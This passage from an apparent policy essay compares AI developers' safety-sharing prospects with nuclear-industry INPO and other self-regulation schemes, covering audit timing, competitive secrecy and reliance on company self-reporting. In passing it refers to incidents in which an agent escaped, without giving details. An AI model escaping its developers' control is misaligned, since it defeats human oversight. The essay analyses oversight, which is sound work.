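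Agent incidents can also be easier to reconstruct than Heartbleed attacks, as Hugging Face's analysis of its intruders showed. If companies keep detailed records and share them, a coalition could learn more from one break-in than the CII could from any number of Heartbleed attacks.

### Reasons to expect worse results

INPO reviewed each nuclear plant about once every two years, and Responsible Care's certificates last three years. The leading AI companies release new models every few months, so an audit on either schedule would often describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

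Rivalry makes it harder for AI developers to share safety lessons than it was for the companies in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Many electric utilities had regional monopolies and regulated prices in INPO's early years, so a company lost little by telling another how it had fixed a valve. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a frank account of how an agent escaped could reveal what the model can do or how its developer trained it. AI developers also depend less on one another's safety than the nuclear companies did. Taylor and Wolak argued that banks don't restrain each other's risks as nuclear companies do, partly because people regard finance as essential. Governments may come to see AI the same way, in which case one company's disaster would threaten the others less.

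Secrecy could undo the benefits of confidential reporting. INPO could keep its reports private without hiding dangerous plants from the government, because the NRC has full-time inspectors at every nuclear plant. AI developers don't appear to have government inspectors on site, so officials depend mainly on what the companies report.
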